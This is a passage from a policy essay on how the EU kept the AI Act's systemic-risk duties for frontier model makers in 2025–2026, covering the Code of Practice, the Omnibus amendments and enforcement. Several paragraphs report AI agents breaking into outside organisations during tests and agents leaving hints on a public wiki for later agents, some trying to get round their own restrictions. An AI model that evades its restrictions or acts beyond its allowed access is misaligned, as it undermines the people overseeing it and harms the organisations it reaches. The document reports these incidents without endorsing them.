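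The critics' complaint was mainly about a government that believed the companies' promises and wanted to buy more AI. It also applies to the safety advocates, because many warnings about losing control of AI assume that it will soon match people. An advocate could reply that a government should prepare for a severe danger even if it is uncertain and some of the people describing it have products to sell. The critics still have a fair point about evidence. Faster progress since 2025 doesn't answer it, because a forecast can come true even if the person who made it relied on sales talk.

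AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that studies the social effects of automated decisions, goes further. Its article *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that large AI companies saw laws such as the AI Act as a threat to their profits, and that by talking about future risks they could make present harms look smaller and portray themselves as the only people able to control the technology. The article notes that the European Commission's 2021 documents did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI.

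If companies promoted fear of severe harm as a strategy, it went badly for them in Brussels. That fear helped produce Article 55, whose duties fall on the same few developers, and in 2025 industry groups were complaining about the burden. The charge of a company strategy fits the Code's list of risks better, since the list has a separate category for loss of control and none for discrimination. But safety advocates and independent experts worked for that outcome, so it is weak evidence for the charge.

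### Whether the wording changes public support

Both sides make claims about persuasion that researchers can test. In a pilot study by Wilson, people spent about three minutes reading one article on superintelligence. Afterwards, 52 per cent were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56 per cent were moderately or much more supportive of US federal regulation.

The effect looks large for three minutes of reading, and it counts against the idea that talk of catastrophe puts people off. But these percentages can't show whether an article about lost jobs or biased hiring software would have had a larger effect. People may also report more concern right after reading a warning than they would feel a month later, and these readers didn't hear lobbyists argue that the rule would reduce investment in their country.

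*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) uses survey data to reach a different recommendation. It accepts that AI could bring catastrophic damage, loss of control and even extinction, but advises campaigners to talk to the public about concrete harms to jobs, relationships and mental health. Such a survey can show what people already care about, but it is less useful for predicting how they would react to an argument they haven't heard, which is the situation ControlAI describes among politicians.

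People's support for AI regulation may depend more on their view of existing rules than on the danger an advocate describes. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analyses survey answers with a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the answers depend on one another. One of the most influential predictors of support for legal requirements was whether respondents thought the EU's current regulation was appropriate. Among those who saw AI mainly as an opportunity, support also depended more on a policy's content than on ideology. If officials are like those respondents, an advocate might do better by pointing to a gap in the existing rules than by describing a worse disaster. However, the study did not test whether an argument could change people's answers.

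All this evidence concerns members of the public. An official has read more, answers to a superior and may have to defend a decision in court, so a message that moves 56 per cent of readers could still fail in a meeting about delegated acts.

### Brussels and the calls to slow down

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations during tests, which gave European leaders a reason to reconsider what they could say publicly. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to "pace the frontier", meaning to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He also wanted outside evaluators to work inside the companies, and an exemption from American competition law so that rival developers could coordinate. Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Europe had put much of this into law in August 2025.

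The Commission reacted in three ways within three days. On 14 September its technology spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not choose between speeding up and slowing down. According to Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*, he said that the Commission wanted the newest models in Europe but would not compromise on safety, and that companies had to prove their services were safe.

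The next day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said an agreement to slow development was not "very realistic", because someone would always want to go faster. She preferred international safety rules and compared AI with nuclear technology, saying people shouldn't do everything that either makes possible. Levante-EMV's *Europa ve "poco realista" la propuesta de Anthropic de un acuerdo global* (2026) reports that she shared some of Silicon Valley's fears, but not the fear that AI threatens humanity's existence. She called cybersecurity the main risk at the time and expected biological risks to come next.

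Von der Leyen took a different line in her annual speech to the European Parliament on 16 September, pointing to the rogue agents and warning that hacking would reach a new level. She also repeated the chief executives' view that it was time to slow down on "self-recursive" models, apparently meaning AI that helps to build its own successors. Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) quotes her conclusion: "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." She promised to invite the main developers for talks, though *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that she named no date or companies.

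Von der Leyen had again based her view of AI on chief executives' statements, ten months after the scientists criticised her for doing so. The two cases differ a little, because a company advertises its product when it promises human-like reasoning but offers to sell less of it for a time when it asks everybody to slow down. A slowdown could also suit a company that is already ahead, however. Safety advocates who welcomed the speech would have had a stronger case if she had cited independent evaluations.

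The language became plainer still on 13 November, when the leaders of all 27 member states met in Dublin for their first summit on AI. Hinton and Arthur Mensch of Mistral addressed them. Burne (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*, reported Hinton's warning about what would happen if people couldn't control AI. Before the meeting, von der Leyen had listed AI escaping control among the risks for discussion, according to Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen*. Afterwards she spoke of "runaway AI" and compared testing new models with testing medicines before sale. LBC's *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind* reported that the Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, said people should design AI for the benefit of mankind and not for its "ruination".

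After that, it was hard to argue that nobody could mention loss of control to a European leader. But the leaders had invited Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and a think tank with eight employees can't count on the same patience. Martin and von der Leyen were also partly repeating what Hinton had told them, which commits a politician to less than a statement of policy would.

The European Council's note for the leaders was milder than Hinton's remarks at the summit about the end of humanity. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, the note raised disinformation and foreign interference in elections, privacy, discrimination and cyber risks to critical infrastructure. Brussels had been discussing these kinds of risk for years. An advocate who relied on the note would have prepared arguments about elections and hospitals rather than human extinction.

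Much of what the leaders said afterwards was about money. Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026) reported that they wanted Europe to adopt AI faster while continuing to contain its risks, and that von der Leyen said technological sovereignty would require at least €500 billion in investment. Estonia and Finland asked for a joint EU system for responding to serious AI incidents. That request is closer to Hinton's subject than the investment plans are, but a government could support it after an ordinary cyberattack without believing that AI might escape human control. The leaders plan to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

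## Whether the reframing protected the systemic-risk rules

Lawmakers left the systemic-risk duties in Article 55 in place when they amended the AI Act in July 2026, and the Commission began to enforce them the next month. It is harder to establish whether the advocates' arguments about growth, sovereignty and security contributed, since lawmakers might have kept the duties anyway. The duties may also have survived mainly on paper, because officials can soften the Code of Practice or understaff the AI Office without amending the law.

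### The model rules before and after the Omnibus

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, keeps the compute threshold, the notification procedure and the four duties of Article 55 as they were in 2024. The changes affecting model makers lie elsewhere:

| Subject | AI Act as adopted in 2024 | After 27 July 2026 |
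|---|---|---|
| Compute presumption for systemic risk | 10^25 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Article 55 | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | The same |
| Start of enforcement against model makers | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| AI systems that the AI Office supervises | Those whose maker also built the underlying model | Also those from another company in the same group, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines |
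| Use of sensitive personal data to find bias | Allowed for makers of high-risk systems | Also allowed for model makers, where strictly necessary |
| High-risk duties in areas such as hiring | From August 2026 | From December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | From August 2027 | From August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure it | Companies must take measures to support it |

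Makers of frontier models therefore got no relief from Article 55, and some now face a stronger supervisor. If one company in the Google group builds a model and another builds an assistant on it, the AI Office now supervises both, except in areas the law leaves to national authorities.

In their July 2025 letter, the chief executives had asked for a two-year pause that included the model rules. Kroet and Genovese, in *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*, reported that Google and several other companies also wanted a grace period to comply with the Code. The Commission did not change the law for them, but it could not fine anyone before August 2026 and had promised to assume that companies that signed the Code were acting in good faith. In practice this was close to a grace period. Writing from the perspective of a firm that represents model makers in the EU, Mätzler calls the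 supervision of that first year "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website, states that the law rolled back nothing already in force. This is right about the model duties but not entirely right about staff training. Companies had been required to ensure their staff's AI literacy since February 2025, and lawmakers softened that duty because they thought it burdened smaller companies in particular. A rule already in force could therefore still be weakened by the Omnibus.

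### What the Code lost and kept

The advocates did less well in the Code of Practice, where the drafters could make concessions without a vote in Parliament. The drafters published earlier versions in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | On the main list of risks | One of four kinds of risk that need special attention |
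| Large-scale discrimination | On the main list in November 2024, optional by March 2025 | No category of its own |
| Evaluation by outsiders | Required | Required for new models, except those "similarly safe" to models that already comply |
| Protection of whistleblowers | A separate commitment | Listed among the signs of a healthy risk culture |

The last row explains why Torchio and Goodger counted whistleblower protection as dropped while the Future of Life Institute still listed it. The final text says companies should not retaliate against staff who report a risk to the authorities, but only as one example of good practice. This is a loss for safety because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company skipped a test. The AI Office has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, but this does not by itself stop an employer from dismissing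 staff who use it.

Keeping outside evaluation was more important. Its value depends on how strictly the AI Office reads the exemption for "similarly safe" models, which could become wide if companies argue that each new version resembles the last. Virkkunen has so far read the duty broadly. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Act obliges makers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. Article 55 requires evaluation but does not mention outside evaluators, who are covered in the Code. If the AI Office holds every company to her reading, the requirement will be stronger than the law's wording suggests.

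The reframing explains little of this pattern. The experts' letter of June 2025, which argued from legal certainty and adoption, reached the Commission 15 days before the final Code came out, leaving little time to change the text. Loss of control had been on the main list since long before the letter. Discrimination came off that list between November and March, before the US government complained by letter in April. Advocates may have made economic arguments to the drafters in private, but the Code explicitly names loss of control, the catastrophic risk that safety advocates cared about most.

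### What the Commission did with its powers

The Commission's powers over model makers work as a sequence, which Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out a few months before they began:

1. The AI Office asks a company for documents and information.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or the panel of independent scientists raises an alert, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so.
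3. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to comply, to reduce the risk, or in extreme cases to withdraw the model from the market.

Before the last step, the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. EU competition authorities close many cases this way, and such commitments would let the AI Office obtain a safer model without years in court.

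*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out the detailed rules for the second step. They are tougher than a supervisor worried only about growth would need. The Commission may ask for a model's weights and for as much access as the company gives its own employees. It may also require the company to switch off logging, so that the company can't see which tests the evaluators run. Before it opens formal proceedings, it can order urgent measures that keep a model off the market.

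So far the office has used only the first of these powers. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission said that more than 30 companies had received them. Mondaq explains that these companies had not published a proper summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office, and that the office asked them about copyright. The office sent separate questions about safety, outside evaluation and monitoring to makers of the most advanced models. Mätzler also reports extra questions on Article 55 for makers of systemic-risk models. The requests are therefore evidence of active enforcement, but mostly of duties that have little to do with severe harm.

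Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, to leave results and hints for later agents. Some tried to get round their own restrictions. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson, confirmed in early September that OpenAI had filed an incident report. He would not say when it had arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met its duty to report without undue delay.

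Regnier's tone hardened within days. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him as saying on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and adding that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. On 9 October Virkkunen met the scientific panel to discuss the incidents, and on 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

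Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted in October that the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction. A month later Virkkunen still described investigations as something the Commission could start. The record up to early December 2026 therefore consists of questions, answers and warnings. This pace isn't unusually slow compared with that of the Commission's Digital Services Act team, which Christoph uses as a comparison for the AI Office. That team opened its first proceedings within months but issued no fines in its first year.

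Lawyers disagree over whether the Act covers unreleased models, which could slow the AI Office down further. A Commission official has said that the office won't apply the rules during tests, but that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On that reading, a company's duties for an unreleased model begin only after its precautions have failed. The office could demand an explanation afterwards, but would have a weaker basis for telling the company beforehand how to isolate its tests.

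### How many people do the checking

Reports differ slightly on how many people work on AI safety at the AI Office. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, puts the number at 40 before the new powers took effect. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 in the unit that evaluates models, close to the 38 that Soares reported. All three figures are far below the 100 the experts' letter had requested. Christoph reports that Pour Demain later recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

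The 38 additional posts that the Commission announced on 31 July may only slightly enlarge the team that reads OpenAI's safety reports. In the memorandum attached to its proposal for the law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the Commission estimated that the AI Office would need 53 full-time staff for its new tasks of supervising more AI systems and running a European sandbox where companies can try out products. It could move 15 from elsewhere, which leaves 38. If these are the same posts, the Commission created them for the work that the Omnibus added.

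Lawmakers took up the advocates' complaint in general terms. In recital 29 of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), part of the explanatory text before the law's articles, they wrote that the Commission should give the AI Office "adequate" people, money and equipment, including permanent staff with technical expertise. But they set no staff number and left the decision to the EU budget, so the Commission could claim to have followed the recital with 50 people or with 150.

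Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the present staff are coping. Companies send their safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports to the AI Office through a confidential online platform, according to the European Commission. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an expert has checked a report closely or nobody has had time to read it.

### Whether officials repeated the advocates' arguments

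If the new arguments persuaded officials, some of those officials should have used them afterwards to defend the model rules. They did say similar things, but nearly every argument had another likely source:

| Argument | What officials said | Where else it could have come from |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Virkkunen called enforcement a step towards AI that people and businesses "can understand and trust" | Trustworthy AI was an aim of the Act from the beginning |
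| Legal certainty | The Commission gave it as a reason for specifying what access evaluators can demand | The Commission had used it in its own draft |
| Regulatory sovereignty | The Commission defended its "sovereign right" to regulate in its territory | It was answering Trump's threats against EU digital law in general |
| Cybersecurity | Virkkunen called it the main area of risk at present | Claude Mythos Preview and the agent incidents |
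| Severe harm | Virkkunen warned of biological weapons and of terrorists obtaining powerful models | Advocates had said this for years, as had some AI companies |

McNeil reported Virkkunen's remark about trust, which she made as enforcement was about to begin. The remark is close to what the advocates say, but an official defending a law will naturally point to its stated aims.

The legal-certainty argument can be checked more closely, because the rules can be compared before and after the Future of Life Institute commented on them. Uuk had praised the draft rules on evaluations for their legal certainty. The final rules keep the kinds of access he supported, and the Commission still justifies them in the same way. But officials had already made that argument before Uuk agreed with it. His support may have had a modest influence by helping them resist companies that wanted less access. He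 had less success when he asked for something new. He wanted emergency measures to be available after proceedings had opened, but Article 5 of the final rules provides for them before proceedings open.

By autumn 2026 Virkkunen was relying mostly on the oldest argument, which advocates could have made in 2023 and which does not depend on the competitiveness agenda. The cash.ch article *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes her as saying that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She suspected that some of the companies' warnings were marketing, but also saw a clear danger that competition would push them to release products they had not tested enough.

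The Commission gives almno explanation in the Omnibus for keeping the model duties. In the section of the memorandum that gives its reasons, it mentions that these duties already apply and names the Code among the measures that "build clarity" about the rules. It does not argue that the duties fall on few companies, protect European sovereignty or help defend hospitals against hackers. This is only weak evidence against the advocates' influence, because officials don't need to explain why they decided not to propose a change. The published proposal would look the same if somebody in the Commission had drafted a delay to Article 55 in October 2025 and a colleague had talked them out of it with a page from the experts' letter.

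There is also no clear period before the reframing to use for comparison, because the Future of Life Institute had made most of its economic arguments by March 2024. Officials who worked on the Act had therefore heard them before Draghi wrote his report. When one of those officials spoke of legal certainty in 2026, the phrase could have come from an advocate's paper, a trade association or a university course in EU law. Internal drafts and minutes from the autumn of 2025 would be better evidence than speeches, because they could show whether anyone proposed delaying the model duties and, if so, why the proposal was dropped.

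### What changed Draghi's target

In 2024, Draghi used the compute threshold as an example of excessive regulation. On 16 September 2025, at the Commission's conference on his report, he called the AI Act "a source of uncertainty" but directed his criticism at the high-risk rules, which he wanted the Commission to pause until it better understood their drawbacks. Kroet and Genovese quote him as saying that the first rules to take effect had "landed without major complications". He added that the Code, which most major developers had signed, and the Commission's guidelines had clarified who was responsible for what.

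He came closer than anyone else to being persuaded by the legal-certainty argument, and he helped the model rules more than any signatory of an open letter did. Officials could follow his advice by delaying the high-risk rules and leaving Article 55 unchanged, which is what the Commission proposed two months later.

Draghi credited the Code and the companies that had signed it. He could observe both for himself, and he may never have read an advocate's paper. Nemitz and Oueslati had warned in June 2025 that officials were treating signatures as the measure of the Code's success. If signatures helped to reassure people like Draghi, the concessions that weakened the Code but made companies willing to sign it may have protected the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. The advocates who fought each concession would then have been unknowingly opposing something that helped to save those duties.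 Nobody can test this, because there was no stricter Code for companies to accept or reject.

### Other reasons for leaving Article 55 alone

Lawmakers explained the Omnibus mostly as a response to poor preparation. In recital 2, they blamed delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities for making the high-risk rules more burdensome than expected. Neither problem affected the model rules, because companies had the Code and a single authority, the AI Office, was already at work. For this reason, an official could have supported delaying the high-risk rules and opposed any change to Article 55 without having an opinion on AI safety.

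The advocates can claim part of the credit for the Code being ready because some of them helped draft it, although the independent experts would presumably have finished a text without them. If the Code's readiness saved the model duties, technical work on the Code probably did more to protect them than any letter about competitiveness.

The cost estimates support the same explanation. The Commission expected the Omnibus to save between €297 million and €433 million. If 11 companies each released two systemic-risk models a year, and compliance cost about €1 million per model, as The Future Society estimated, abolishing Article 55 would save about €22 million a year, mostly for American companies. That would do little to help a commissioner show European manufacturers that the Commission had listened to them. The softening of the staff-training duty also fits this explanation, because that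 duty had applied to small companies across Europe.

The advocates themselves argued that the duties are light and fall on a few firms, but that argument can be correct without having persuaded anyone. The Commission knew which companies trained large models and could reach the same conclusion without help. If the advocates made a difference, it was probably by helping people who knew the law less well to distinguish its two halves, such as ministers and members of Parliament who heard complaints about "the AI Act" as a whole. That is plausible, but such influence leaves almost no record.

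OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft also reduced the pressure on the rules by signing the Code. A company that has publicly accepted the Code will find it awkward to campaign a few months later against the duties it is based on.

The effect of American pressure is harder to judge. The US government had told the Commission not to adopt the Code in its existing form, so weakening the model rules would have looked like surrender, and this may have made officials more stubborn. But the EU delayed the high-risk rules, which also apply to American companies, under the same tariff threats. Fear of looking weak therefore can't be the whole reason it left the model rules alone.

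The agent incidents of 2026 can't explain why Article 55 survived, because lawmakers signed the Omnibus on 8 July, before anyone had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 didn't change the model duties. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026 and replaced them on 16 June with the text it had agreed with the governments (European Parliament, 2026). Claude Mythos Preview came out in April, early enough to discourage a late attempt to weaken the duties, though the draft law already left them alone.

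The incidents help explain how the Commission has behaved since. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) linked the late-August requests for information to them, and Regnier raised the possibility of a recall in response to a journalist's question about OpenAI's agents. Without the incidents, the AI Office might well have spent its first autumn asking about training data instead.

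### The comparison with the high-risk rules

The best available comparison is between the AI Act's model rules and its high-risk rules. In their July 2025 letter, the rights groups defended both for the same reasons, including Europe's competitive advantage. The groups objected again in April 2026, but lawmakers delayed the high-risk rules and left the model rules alone.

The wording was the same for both sets of rules, so it can't account for the different results. At a minimum, presenting a rule as good for competitiveness was not enough to save it.

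The comparison can't show how much the framing contributed to the outcome for the model rules, however. The two sets of rules differed in almost everything that mattered to officials:

- The high-risk rules applied to thousands of ordinary companies, many of them European, while the model rules applied to perhaps a dozen.
- The high-risk rules had not started, so a delay spared companies a new burden. A delay to the model rules would have suspended duties that companies were already meeting.
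- National authorities had to enforce the high-risk rules, and many member states were late in designating theirs.
- Large European manufacturers wanted the high-risk delay, while the main opponents of the model rules were American.

The two cases differ in so many ways that the framing could have been useless in both, or could have helped in both while the high-risk rules had too much against them to be saved. Telling which is true would require a second set of rules that also covered few firms and had a finished code and a single regulator, but that advocates had defended only by warning of the danger. No such case exists. The framing itself also differed somewhat after the shared letter was sent, because the safety groups made arguments about cyberattacks and the small number of firms that the rights groups did not.

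One addition to the Omnibus, a simplification law, casts some doubt on the idea that advocates had to talk about growth. During the negotiations, lawmakers added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Commission had not listed this ban among the measures in its proposal. In recital 11, lawmakers justified it by the harm to women and children, and called non-consensual images a form of sexual violence. They did not claim that it would help European companies compete. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The maximum fine is more than twice that for breaking Article 55.

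The harm in this case was already happening to identifiable people, and few companies would want to defend such software in public. In 2025, by contrast, the safety advocates were warning about events that had not yet happened, and the companies concerned were among the richest in the world. An argument from harm alone might have failed then, even though it succeeded for the ban a year later. The advocates had less need for other arguments by the time Virkkunen was asking how many incidents had occurred in Europe.
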